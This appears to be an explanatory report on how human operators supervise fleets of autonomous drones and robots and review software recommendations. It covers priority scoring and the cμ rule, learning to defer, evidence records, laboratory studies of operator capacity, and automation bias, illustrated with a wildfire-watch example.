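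Engineers can use covariance intersection to combine two estimates when nobody knows how strongly they depend on each other. Ordinary fusion adds the information in two independent estimates. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of that information, so the result doesn't become overconfident whatever the correlation. Suppose one drone locates a fire to within 20 metres east to west and 100 metres north to south, and a second drone does the reverse. Fusion that assumes independence gives an uncertainty of about 20 metres in both directions, while covariance intersection with equal weights gives 28 metres. If the two drones had identical uncertainties, covariance intersection would not reduce them. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that independence routinely fails in groups of robots, so the wider figure often reflects the real uncertainty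 better.

Treating the three smoke reports as one gives a 5% probability of fire. This avoids overcounting correlated evidence, but it could endanger the village if it leads the operator to dismiss a real fire. The software could show the operator the range from 5% to 56% and recommend the observation that would narrow it. A fourth ordinary camera would help little, but a thermal camera that found heat, with an independent likelihood ratio of 20, would raise the 5% to 50%.

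### A score for each recommendation

Once the software has grouped the reports, it can rank the recommendations by how much good each minute of a person's attention is likely to do:

score = harm at stake × chance that review changes the outcome / review minutes

With invented values for the wildfire watch:

| Recommendation | Harm at stake | Chance that review changes the outcome | Review time | Score |
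|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch a crew | 20 units | 30% | 4 minutes | 1.5 |
| Evacuate a village | 100 units | 10% | 10 minutes | 1.0 |
| Move a relay | 1 unit | 20% | Half a minute | 0.4 |

The crew dispatch ranks first because the operator can decide it in four minutes and is more likely to change the outcome, although the evacuation has five times as much harm at stake.

The chance that a review changes the outcome depends on what would happen without one. Under management by consent, a review helps if the recommendation is right and the person approves it. The 10% for the evacuation might come from multiplying a 12.5% chance that the fire will reach the village by an 80% chance that the reviewer recognises the danger. Under management by exception, a review helps only if the recommendation is wrong and the person stops it in time. The same recommendation can therefore score very differently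 under the two arrangements. A fuller calculation would also subtract the harm reviewers do by approving needless evacuations or stopping necessary ones.

Double counting distorts this score. Suppose the software needs consent to send a crew to the "smoke" the three drones reported. If it treats one reflection as three independent sightings, its estimate of the probability of a fire will be almost 12 times too high, and so, roughly, will the score.

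Now suppose the evacuation has a 12-minute deadline, after which the fire will cut the road. If the operator starts with the crew dispatch, the evacuation review ends after 14 minutes, two minutes too late. If the operator starts with the evacuation, that review ends after ten minutes and the crew dispatch review after 14, which is soon enough if the crew has half an hour. The order becomes evacuation, crew, relay. The relay move would fit in before the evacuation, but would leave only a minute and a half for the evacuation review to overrun.

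### The cμ rule

The score resembles a well-known result in scheduling. Suppose every recommendation loses 1% of its expected benefit for each minute until its review ends. The expected benefit is the harm at stake multiplied by the chance that review changes the outcome, which gives ten units for the evacuation and six for the crew dispatch. Reviewing the crew dispatch first delays the evacuation review by four minutes and loses 10 × 1% × 4 = 0.4 units. Reviewing the evacuation first delays the crew dispatch review by ten minutes and loses 6 × 1% × 10 = 0.6 units. The reviewer should therefore start with the crew dispatch, which the score also ranks first.

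Researchers call the general version the cμ rule, or Smith's rule. Here c is the penalty for each minute a job waits, and μ is the rate at which the server completes jobs of that type, or one divided by their average service time. The server always takes the job with the highest c × μ. *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014) credits the result to Smith and to Cox and Smith. According to *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021), the rule is optimal for a single server with any pattern of arrivals if service times follow a geometric distribution.

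The score for recommendations matches the cμ rule only if the loss from a minute's delay is proportional to the whole expected benefit. This is not the case when there is a deadline. Delaying the evacuation by up to two minutes loses almost none of its benefit, but any longer delay loses all of it.

The generalised cμ rule covers waiting costs that change over time. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) describes it as multiplying a job's current waiting cost by its current completion rate, and assumes that waiting costs never fall as a job gets older. A missed deadline breaks this assumption, because the waiting cost falls to zero once the road has gone. The rule also uses only the current cost, so it could leave the evacuation waiting until it was too late. The software therefore needs a separate check. It can subtract the review time from the deadline to find the latest safe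 start, and move an item up whenever the next job in the list would run past that point.

This check has to consider the whole list. If only the relay move is waiting, the operator can do it before the evacuation, but doing the longer crew review first would make the evacuation late. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves a related result for software agents that share one person. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person or continue with other work. No ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. The paper's method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The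 model also lets an agent withdraw a question if it finds the answer while waiting. A drone that regains its radio link could likewise cancel its request before the operator spends time on it.

### Experiments with robots' requests

Robots' requests to an operator form the same kind of queue. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a scheduling algorithm that favours tasks which return robots to autonomous operation sooner. In simulations, robots spent less time out of action than under standard or similar algorithms, and they surveyed an area much faster than when the operator took requests in order of arrival. The simulations did not account for anything a human operator might lose when software chooses the next task.

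In the first experiment in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, University of Pittsburgh and CMU), 30 people used six simulated robots to search an office building for victims, and had to rescue robots that got into trouble. They worked with no alarms, with a list of every robot in trouble, or with one alarm at a time in order of arrival. Every fault was equally hard to fix, so the order shouldn't have mattered. Over a 15-minute session, delays in noticing faults added up to 933 seconds with the full list, 1,120 with single alarms and 1,210 with none. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant. People with the full list were also quicker to select a robot whose camera showed a victim, but the number of victims found did not differ significantly.

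The second experiment used eight robots and four types of fault that took different times to fix. The researchers compared showing the full list of alarms with showing one alarm at a time, either in order of arrival or with the shortest repair first. Shortest-first is the cμ rule for jobs with equal waiting costs, and in theory it gets the most jobs done.

| Average per session | Full list | Single alarms, shortest first | Single alarms, order of arrival |
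|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

People who saw the full list and chose freely fixed about as many faults as those whom the software directed to the shortest job. Once they had selected a robot, they also marked a victim in about a third less time than people who received alarms in order of arrival. Lewis and colleagues interpret this as better situation awareness. However, the people who chose freely missed the most victims and were more frustrated, perhaps because monitoring the list and choosing a robot took attention away from the search.

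Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same results. In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) found no significant difference between shortest-first and the best condition on any measure except missed victims, and concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. In the later paper, Lewis and colleagues emphasised that operators worked less efficiently when software dictated the next robot. They suggested that either the operators had to rebuild their awareness at every switch or the software's choice conflicted with their own plans.

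Both single-alarm conditions hid the other requests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a recommended order from the effect of losing the overview. A ranked list that stays visible and lets the operator choose another item might keep the benefits of both the recommended order and the overview, but neither experiment tested one. Shortest-first would also be a poor rule for the wildfire watch, because it doesn't account for harm and would put the ten-minute evacuation review last.

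### Choosing which cases a person sees

Ranking can't help if more cases arrive than anyone can review. Researchers who study "learning to defer" design software that decides some cases itself and passes others to an expert. In the simplest version, the software passes on the cases where its predictions are least certain, which can waste the expert's time on cases that are just as hard for a person.

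Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that a person who can take only a tenth of the cases should get the tenth where they improve most on the software. Suppose the software and the operator are each right on 60% of smoke pictures taken at dusk, but in daylight the software is right on 80% and the operator on 95%. The operator should take the daylight pictures, even though the software is more likely to be wrong at dusk. In the general solution, each decision-maker has a penalty for using up limited capacity, and each case goes to whoever has the highest expected performance after subtracting that penalty.

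Sending a case for review can delay later cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to an expert. It should pass on a question only if the expected loss from its own error exceeds the loss from the review plus the extra delay for later cases. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 20 units and a review as a loss of two. With an empty queue, the model should pass on every question it is less than 90% likely to answer correctly. If the queue is long enough for another case to add four units of delay, the threshold falls to 70%. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue helped when the experts had a backlog, but gave no benefit when they finished each case before the next arrived. The method assumes that experts are always right, which makes reviews look more useful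 than they are.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, drop that assumption. Their software estimates how likely each expert is to be right about a case, then assigns the whole batch of cases to minimise the cost of errors within each person's workload limit. In fraud-detection tests, this cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The nine fraud analysts were synthetic, so the tests didn't measure how real analysts would respond to the assignments. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also models how a person's performance changes as their workload accumulates, and sets lower and upper limits on the work each person receives.

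All of these methods still require assigning a value to harm. A threshold that is sensible for an error valued at 20 units of harm would be dangerous if the software treated a missed evacuation as an ordinary error.

### Guessed values and neglected items

In the example without a deadline, the crew dispatch scores 1.5 and the evacuation scores 1.0. If the harm at stake in the evacuation were 160 units instead of 100, the order would reverse. Nobody can measure such values precisely, so the people responsible should set them before the fire season and test which rankings change when the values vary. If two scores are close, the display can show them as a tie and let the operator decide.

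The software may also put an item in the wrong category. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) corrects for this in a version of the cμ rule for content moderation, where AI sorts online comments into queues for human reviewers. The rule weights the harm of each true category by how often the software confuses it with the predicted one. Suppose 5% of the items labelled as one unit of harm really carry 20. The average harm is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 units, nearly twice the labelled value. In a simulation with ten categories, this correction beat the best of 672 versions of a much more complicated learning method.

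Rare, grave events are harder to rank. If review has only a 1% chance of changing the outcome of an evacuation, the evacuation's score falls from 1.0 to 0.1, below the relay move. A steady stream of relay moves could then keep it off the operator's screen. A reserved channel would prevent this by guaranteeing a quick first look at every item above a set level of harm, however improbable it seems. Six one-minute looks an hour would raise the operator's utilisation from 58% to 68%, before any full reviews. The channel must stay small, because it gives no protection if designers label half the alerts as grave.

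Low-value items can also wait indefinitely. *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* notes that when a server is close to full capacity, fixed priorities leave almost the whole backlog in the lowest class. One remedy is ageing, which raises an item's score as it waits. But a relay move that gained 0.05 a minute would overtake a new evacuation recommendation after 12 minutes. The increase should therefore reflect the harm caused by delay and stop below the scores of grave items. Some requests, such as a second look at a warm patch that has since cooled, should expire instead.

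All these rules work less well when alerts arrive in bursts. When the wind changes, dozens of drones may report smoke within a minute. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show that fixed thresholds work badly when the number of posts and the number of reviewers fluctuate. Their software sends a post for review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the machine is greater than the estimated loss from delay, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) extends the idea to customer service, where the controller decides both how much to spend on a chatbot's attempt and which human queue to serve next.

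On the wildfire watch, a threshold that changes with the length of the queue would leave more decisions to software or more recommendations unread when the fire was at its worst. That may be acceptable for relay moves, but grave recommendations need a fixed threshold and a second reviewer whom the control room can call in.

The software can't learn from cases that nobody checks. Saketos and colleagues point out that if a system becomes overconfident about one type of case, it stops sending that type for review, so reviewers never catch the mistake. Lykouris and Weng put cases the software needs to learn from in a priority queue, which they limit to one case at a time to avoid overloading the reviewers.

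Random audits of low-ranked items would serve a similar purpose on the wildfire watch. If auditors checked 300 randomly chosen items and found no serious mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. The ranking rule could still miss one fire in every few hundred items, so audits can reveal a bad rule but can't prove that a rule will catch rare disasters.

### Sending each item to someone who can decide

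Ranking a recommendation first helps little if the person who sees it can't approve it. If the incident commander reviews the evacuation while the operator reviews the crew dispatch, both reviews can start at once and neither has to be ranked above the other. But the commander also has a queue, which the software has to rank separately. With a 12-minute deadline and a ten-minute review, the commander has two minutes to open the recommendation. If the commander doesn't open it in that time, the software should alert a deputy with the same authority.

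Ramchurn and colleagues built this kind of routing into their disaster-response system. Software turned reports from the public into targets for drones, and a commander checked what the drones found. A planning program then proposed tasks for ground teams. A "Silver" commander, who directs the teams from headquarters, could edit or approve each proposal before the teams received it.

The researchers compared this arrangement with an earlier version in which the planner instructed the teams directly and headquarters could intervene only by sending messages. They ran two trials of each version as a game on a university campus, each with two people at headquarters and eight responders. Responders accepted 24 of 51 assignments in the earlier version. In the later one, headquarters approved 39 of 45 assignments and responders accepted 30 of those 39. The later version also had a better planning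 algorithm and clearer maps, so the commander's approval was only one possible reason for the improvement.

### What the evidence record contains

An authorised person who receives one line of text about an evacuation needs a way back to the observations behind it. The evidence record provides this link. For the wildfire watch it could contain:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Observations, each with source, time and confidence | Drone 14, ordinary camera, 14:02:10, smoke, 70% |
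| Shared origins | Drones 14, 17 and 22 use the same detection model and photographed the same roof |
| Contrary evidence | Drone 31's thermal camera found no heat at 14:03 |
| Missing data | No pictures of the north slope since 13:40; nearest wind sensor offline |
| Software | Versions of the detection model and ranking rule |
| Alternatives rejected | Wait for another thermal picture: the drone is nine minutes away |
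| Decision | Who decided, when, what they opened and why |
| Outcome | What the crew found on the ground |

Missing data needs its own entry because a lack of heat reports could mean that a drone looked and found nothing or that no drone looked. Recording the software version lets investigators find every recommendation that a faulty model produced. Listing rejected alternatives helps the commander see whether there is a safer middle option between evacuating and doing nothing, such as warning residents to get ready. Recording the outcome allows the guessed probabilities to be corrected later. Removing a duplicate should only hide it from the main display, because an investigator may need to check whether the software wrongly treated two separate observations as one.

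Ramchurn and colleagues recorded where each piece of information came from, its provenance, using a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. The standard links each item to the items it was derived from and to the person or program responsible. In one example, public reports led to a drone target, which a commander labelled as damaged infrastructure. That label led to a task for the ground teams and then to a plan that another commander confirmed.

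The software could also follow these links forwards. When someone corrected the label to a water source, it could find every later item that depended on the mistake and alert the commander who had confirmed the plan. In tests, such alerts arrived in less than a minute. On the wildfire watch, the same method could be used to warn an incident commander that the smoke which had prompted an evacuation order was a reflection, in time to reconsider the order.

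The record can't show every shared origin. Bara notes that two sensors with separate histories may be affected by the same environmental noise, and that people or programs may give false information about their sources. An entry of "no known shared origin" therefore doesn't prove independence.

### Summary first, originals on demand

Nobody can read the full record for every relay move, so the display should start with a summary and let the reader open more detail. For an evacuation, the first level could show the proposed action, the deadline, the range of probabilities and the strongest contrary evidence. It should also show the number of independent sources, because "40 reports" may all describe the same reflection. The second level could show the grouped observations on a map, and the third could show the original pictures and readings. It takes experiments to show whether people make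 better decisions with this evidence in front of them.

If a language model writes the summary, every factual statement in it needs a link to the original observation. Bara explains that a model told only to paraphrase may correct, supplement or reinterpret a report with knowledge from its training. A drone's report of "pale haze near the ridge" could become "smoke on the ridge", which is a stronger claim than the original. A link lets the commander open the picture and see haze. The display should mark any statement that can't be linked to an observation as the model's inference. The software must also keep the summary out of the pool of reports, or the next round of aggregation may count it as a new sighting of smoke.

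## Laboratory experiments on the number of vehicles

The fan-out equation and the queueing model predict an operator's limit from a few measured times. A more direct method is to give people different numbers of simulated vehicles and see when their performance gets worse. The limits found this way range from one vehicle to about 12, mainly because participants did very different tasks.

### Aircraft and missiles

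Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise one to four simulated aircraft using manual control, management by consent or management by exception. According to a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, management by consent produced the best performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. Unreliable automation reduced trust and performance, especially when operators had more aircraft.

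Cummings and Mitchell's air-defence experiment seems to show the opposite, since waiting reduced capacity least under management by exception. Workload may explain the difference, because management by consent keeps operators informed about each aircraft when they have time to spare, but delays the aircraft when they are busy.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had operators redirect 8, 12 or 16 cruise missiles to new targets in flight, and found that operators could control up to 12. The missiles steered and navigated by themselves, and flew fast, in one direction and with limited fuel, so the operator had little to do except choose targets. Supervising 12 drones that search, return and recharge would be much more work.

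Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the largest number of vehicles that operators controlled effectively in several simulator studies. Software kept the vehicles stable in all of them, but the studies differed in who handled navigation and who made mission decisions, such as what to attack:

| Simulated vehicles | Navigation | Mission decisions | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Operator | Operator | 1 |
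| The same, with an autopilot | Software, by consent | Operator | 2 |
| The same, with automatic alerts | Operator | Software, by consent | 2 |
| Aircraft in Ruff's experiments | Software, by consent or exception | Software, by consent | 4 |
| Combat drones that propose targets | Software, by consent | Software, by consent | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software, by consent | Software offers options or asks for consent | 5 |
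| Munitions that search for targets | Software alone | Software, by consent or exception | 8 |
| Cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, by consent | 12 |

The number of vehicles one person can supervise rises with the amount of automation, but the comparison is rough because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards and the original researchers generally relied on expert observation to decide whether performance was acceptable. The figure for search munitions is also based on the assumption that the munitions could find targets and divide the work without help, which no operational system could do at the time.

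For the attack on air defences, researchers measured performance by the total cost of fuel, missed targets and delays, and used an experiment to model how that cost changed with the number of drones. The best number was between two and four, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five.

### Robots in mazes and damaged buildings

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings gave 12 people, mostly students, teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. In each eight-minute session, the robots had to carry objects out of a maze before it blew up. The robots planned their own routes, but the operator chose their destinations and could change the routes. Before a robot could pick up an object, the operator also had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying the object on video. The score was the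 number of objects collected minus the number of robots left in the maze.

People collected more objects as the team grew from two robots to six, but eight robots brought no further improvement. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth. If replacing a robot cost as much as ten objects are worth, four robots would be the better choice, even though people collected fewer objects with four than with six.

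Operators spent only 2.3 seconds less on each interaction with eight robots than with two, but neglect time rose sharply as the team grew. People with two robots kept correcting the robots' routes, while people with eight usually left a robot alone until it reached its destination. The larger teams also went deeper into the maze, so their journeys took longer. As the team grew, operators became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

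A designer who measures neglect time on a small team of robots may underestimate how many robots a person can handle. When Crandall and Cummings used measurements from larger teams, the basic fan-out equation predicted higher limits. Its predictions fell within the observed range only with measurements from six or eight robots. Including waiting times made the predictions more consistent but too low.

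Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, used a more realistic simulation in which people searched for disaster victims with four, eight or 12 robots. Performance peaked at a larger team size, improving between four and eight robots and deteriorating between eight and 12. As the team grew, workload rose and each robot contributed less.

In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) tried to find which part of the job limited performance. Some people directed the robots and used their cameras to look for victims, while others only had to explore as wide an area as possible. Performance at the full task rose and fell just as in the 2008 paper, but the two papers may describe the same data, so they probably shouldn't count as independent confirmations. In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang,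 Hsu and colleagues (2010) concluded that navigation was the limiting task. They recommended automating it first and leaving people to identify the victims.

Changing the video display made much less difference. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search*, found that operators with four, eight or 12 robots performed very similarly overall with asynchronous and live video, though they marked victims' locations slightly more accurately with live video. The researchers had hoped that asynchronous video would help operators with larger teams by reducing the time pressure of switching between robots.

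### Swarms that grow and shrink

In most experiments, the number of vehicles stays the same throughout a session. On the wildfire watch, it changes as drones leave to recharge, break down and return. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes matter in two online studies with 16 and 18 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

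In the first study, the swarm had between four and 20 drones and changed by at most two from one clip to the next. For a given number of drones, participants tended to report the same or lower workload if the swarm had just grown, and the same or higher workload if it had just shrunk, than if its size had not changed. For example, ten drones could feel harder to watch after a clip with 12 than after a clip with eight. Accuracy showed no clear pattern.

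The second study used 8 to 24 drones and larger changes in swarm size. The effect on workload persisted when the swarm changed by four drones but disappeared when it changed by eight or more. This time, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change surprises people and makes them mentally start afresh. They recommend adding drones a few at a time and removing many at once.

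The evidence for this advice is weak. The researchers predicted that large changes would move workload ratings further from their usual level, but the ratings moved closer to it. This might reflect a mental reset, or the original effect might be small and inconsistent. The paper compares averages and reports no significance tests. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often detect a missing drone automatically, so real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems.

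### Several requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how people cope when several vehicles need help at once. The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote operation. One to four simulated driverless cars needed help at the same time when they reached road works, and the participant had two minutes to guide them all through.

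Participants guided cars by drawing a path with the mouse, placing a series of waypoints, or choosing from up to three paths that the software suggested. A participant who did not zoom out needed at least ten drawn paths, seven sets of waypoints or three choices to guide one car through. Participants missed more requests as the number of cars rose, and with four cars they missed far more when drawing paths than with the other methods. Cars waited the least when participants chose a suggested path.

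Average workload on a 20-point scale was 5.5 with one request, 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. They also write that people were most satisfied with two requests, but one request scored better than two on their satisfaction scale, where lower scores are better.

This limit applies to requests, so the fleet can be much larger. Suppose 60 cars each need help once every ten hours, at random times, and each case takes two minutes. The operator receives six requests an hour on average, and there is only about a 2% chance that two or more others will arrive while one case is in progress. But if many cars' routes pass through the same road works, four requests could easily arrive at once.

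The participants spent only a few percent of their viewing time on the list of waiting requests, so even a well-ranked list may have little effect if the operator is absorbed in the current case. One participant suggested switching the main view to the most urgent car after a short warning. This would draw attention to the car but could interrupt the operator at a bad moment.

### Several hazards around one vehicle

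Some vehicles also take more attention to watch than others. In the 2026 hazard-monitoring experiment by Wang and colleagues at Cranfield University, 18 people watched one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone, while up to three other vehicles converged on it almost simultaneously. The participants then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and rated their own awareness and workload.

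Hazards could approach the car from eight positions on one level, and the drone from 14 positions at three heights. People reported lower awareness and higher workload when they watched the drone than when they watched the car. They did the task with screens, with a vest that vibrated to indicate each hazard's direction, or with both. For the drone, the average awareness score was 16.0 with screens alone. With the vest, it was 21.5 whether or not the screens were on, about the same as the 21.3 for watching the car on screens.

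Workload didn't differ significantly between the displays, although with 18 people the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. The published analysis covers the participants' ratings but not the accuracy of their reports, so the vest may have made people more confident without making them more accurate. A vest that signals three hazards around one drone could become confusing if it had to represent 60 drones.

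### Long, quiet watches

Experiments that last a few minutes keep people busy, but many supervisors spend most of their time waiting. Shifts for operators of the Predator, a US military drone, can last up to 12 hours, according to MIT News. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles largely organised their own work, and the operator had to provide input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. If each input took 30 seconds, the operator would be busy 2% to 5% of the time.

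The participants were distracted for almost half of the session, and their ability to stay focused on the task declined. Yet they generally responded faster to events as the hours passed, perhaps because of practice. The best performer paid full or divided attention most of the time. The second-best was only 1% worse despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, because he regularly switched his attention back to the vehicles. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

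These results suggest that checking at the right moments matters more than constant attention. But an operator might still miss a danger that develops between checks without causing an alert. On the wildfire watch, an operator who checks every ten minutes could respond promptly to a low battery but miss a gradual change in the wind. When a large fire is then detected, the operator has to catch up on the situation just as the work increases.

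Giving a bored operator more drones might help, but only if the extra drones create useful work. Drones that need no attention would leave the operator just as bored and add to the number needing help in an emergency. Varying the workload may be more useful. Hunt and colleagues cite an experiment by Devlin and others in which people controlling drones performed better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant.

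### Sharing a fleet

A second operator can take some of the work when a fleet is too much for one person. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*. Participants searched a simulated area for bombs with six robots, or for bombs and mines with 14. The bomb-sniffing robots needed close guidance, while the mine-sweepers could search an area by themselves. Partners saw the same map, exchanged typed messages and could each command any robot.

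| Average over 20 minutes | One operator | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found with six robots | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Mines found with 14 robots | 28 | 30.5 |
| Active robots per operator, with six robots | 3.5 | 2.2 |

With twice the staff, the pairs found 42% more bombs and 9% more mines. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the task. There were only five buildings to search for bombs, so extra active robots didn't speed up the search much. Most mines lay near the building entrances, and once the operators had cleared those mines, the rest were harder to find and mattered less.

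The main benefit of working in pairs was spare attention. During the search for bombs and mines, a simulated commander sent the participants questions. People in pairs each answered 42% more of these questions than people working alone, and they reported 27% less time pressure.

Many pairs divided the work, with one person looking for mines and the other for bombs. The more unequally partners divided the mine-sweepers, the more mines the pair found (a correlation of 0.89). There was no such relationship for bombs. Specialising may not have caused the improvement for mines, because a pair in which one person ran many mine-sweepers would probably find more mines anyway.

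Sharing also creates problems. If partners gave one robot conflicting commands, it followed the latest. That may be tolerable for a search route but not for an evacuation order, where everyone has to know whose decision counts. Partners also have to spend time telling each other what they are doing. In a computer model, Whetten and colleagues subtracted 20% from a pair's output to account for this. Two operators with five robots each still outperformed one operator with ten, because they had time to help robots before the robots' performance fell to the minimum. However, the 20% was an assumption, and the model left out operator errors and any loss from switching between robots.

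The pairs in the experiment may also have cooperated unusually well, since nine of the 16 were married couples and the rest were friends who had signed up together. Control-room staff who have just changed shifts might need more time to coordinate.

### Why the limits differ

The task and the vehicles' autonomy explain much of the variation. Redirecting a missile takes one decision, while searching a damaged building with a robot takes many. A limit of 8 to 12 robots under direct human control therefore doesn't apply to the wildfire watch, whose 60 drones navigate by themselves.

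A better interface lets one operator supervise more vehicles only if it speeds up the task that limits how many they can handle. Suggested paths helped greatly in the road-works experiment because drawing a path was slow. Asynchronous video made it easier to switch between search robots, but the operators still had to navigate them.

Limited training probably lowers the results too. Some participants in the road-works experiment asked for a way to reverse a car or jump to the end of its path, although the interface already offered both. Trained operators would know this, so they might handle more requests. But they would also be older on average than these students and would work whole shifts, often with delayed video. Colley and colleagues left out video delays and regard their data as close to a best case.

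The number of vehicles one person can supervise can depend on the standard of acceptable performance. In the maze experiment, someone who counted only the objects collected would choose six robots, while someone who cared mainly about losing no robots would choose two or four. Judging by workload gives a third answer, because workload can rise while output is still improving, as it did when the number of search robots increased from four to eight.

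### Rare, grave decisions

Short simulations are useful for comparing designs, because differences between people matter less when the same person tries three interfaces with the same number of vehicles. Researchers can also record every click and delay, which is how Crandall and Cummings discovered that people supervising small teams of robots interfered with robots that could have continued alone. A large difference found in a simulation may well appear in real control rooms, even if the exact times change.

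Rare but grave mistakes are much harder to measure. The 23 people in the road-works experiment handled 690 requests. If each had been an evacuation decision, and people made a fatal mistake in one out of every 1,000, there would be an even chance that the experiment contained no fatal mistakes. To show reliably that a new display halved this error rate, researchers would need about 47,000 decisions with each display.

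Researchers can make emergencies more frequent, but then participants expect them. A drone disappeared in every clip that Hunt and colleagues showed, and hazards appeared in every trial at Cranfield. A wildfire operator may see hundreds of false alarms over several weeks without a serious fire. Someone who knows that an emergency is coming will probably notice it sooner and believe it more readily.

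The consequences also differ. In the maze experiment, losing a robot only reduced the score, and the best player won a $100 gift certificate. An incident commander has to consider deaths, needless evacuations and personal responsibility. Fear of making a mistake could make the commander more careful or cause a dangerous delay, and a game with student volunteers can't show which is more likely. All the experiments in this section also used simulated vehicles, unlike the swarm exercises of DARPA, the US military research agency.

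Operators can also keep up with several vehicles while making bad decisions. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a study by Dunlap (2006) in which people supervised four, six or eight simulated combat drones that proposed targets for approval. The proposals were usually correct, and operators began to accept them without checking, which partly explains how they kept up with the requests. At higher levels of automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets.

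## Experiments on how people judge machine recommendations

Ranking can shorten a queue of recommendations, but the person reading it may still misjudge them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. On the wildfire watch, a supervisor who over-relies on the system could evacuate a village because of a sunlit roof mistaken for fire, and one who under-relies on it could leave residents in the path of a real fire.

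Automation bias is following a machine's advice when other available information shows the advice is wrong. For example, an operator shows automation bias if software reports smoke, a thermal camera finds no heat, and the operator ignores the camera and sends a crew anyway. If the operator had only pictures in which a cloud of dust looked like smoke, sending a crew would be a mistake but not automation bias, because no available information contradicted the software. Experiments on automation bias therefore have to give people a way to discover that the advice is wrong.

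*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Their experiment and the others below that tested wrong advice measured only errors of commission. Errors of omission also matter on the watch, because an operator who trusts the ranking may never look at a fire the software put at the bottom of the list.

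### Wrong advice about missiles and aircraft

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested recommendations about which missile to divert to a new target. They were designing a display for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that can change target in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike, and an operator would have to choose among them quickly when a new target appeared.

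Sixty-four students each made two such choices from a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to redirect each missile. In one trial, the table also ranked three candidate missiles with circles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best fit. Half of the students also received intelligence that made the ranking algorithm's recommendation wrong, because the algorithm could not take it into account.

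The ranking made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students with a wrong ranking chose the wrong missile significantly more often than students with a correct one. They took no longer to decide, so the conflict between the ranking and the intelligence apparently didn't make them stop and think. The wrong ranking may not explain the whole difference, because these students had extra information to absorb. Each student made only one decision with a ranking, too few to estimate how often a trained operator would make this mistake.

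In response, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the software would still rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, because fixed rules can determine that, but would no longer rank the rest. They planned to reconsider after seeing how people used a more realistic version. Wildfire software could similarly rule out crews that can't reach a hot spot in time and let the operator choose among the others, but the operator would lose the time that a ranking saves.

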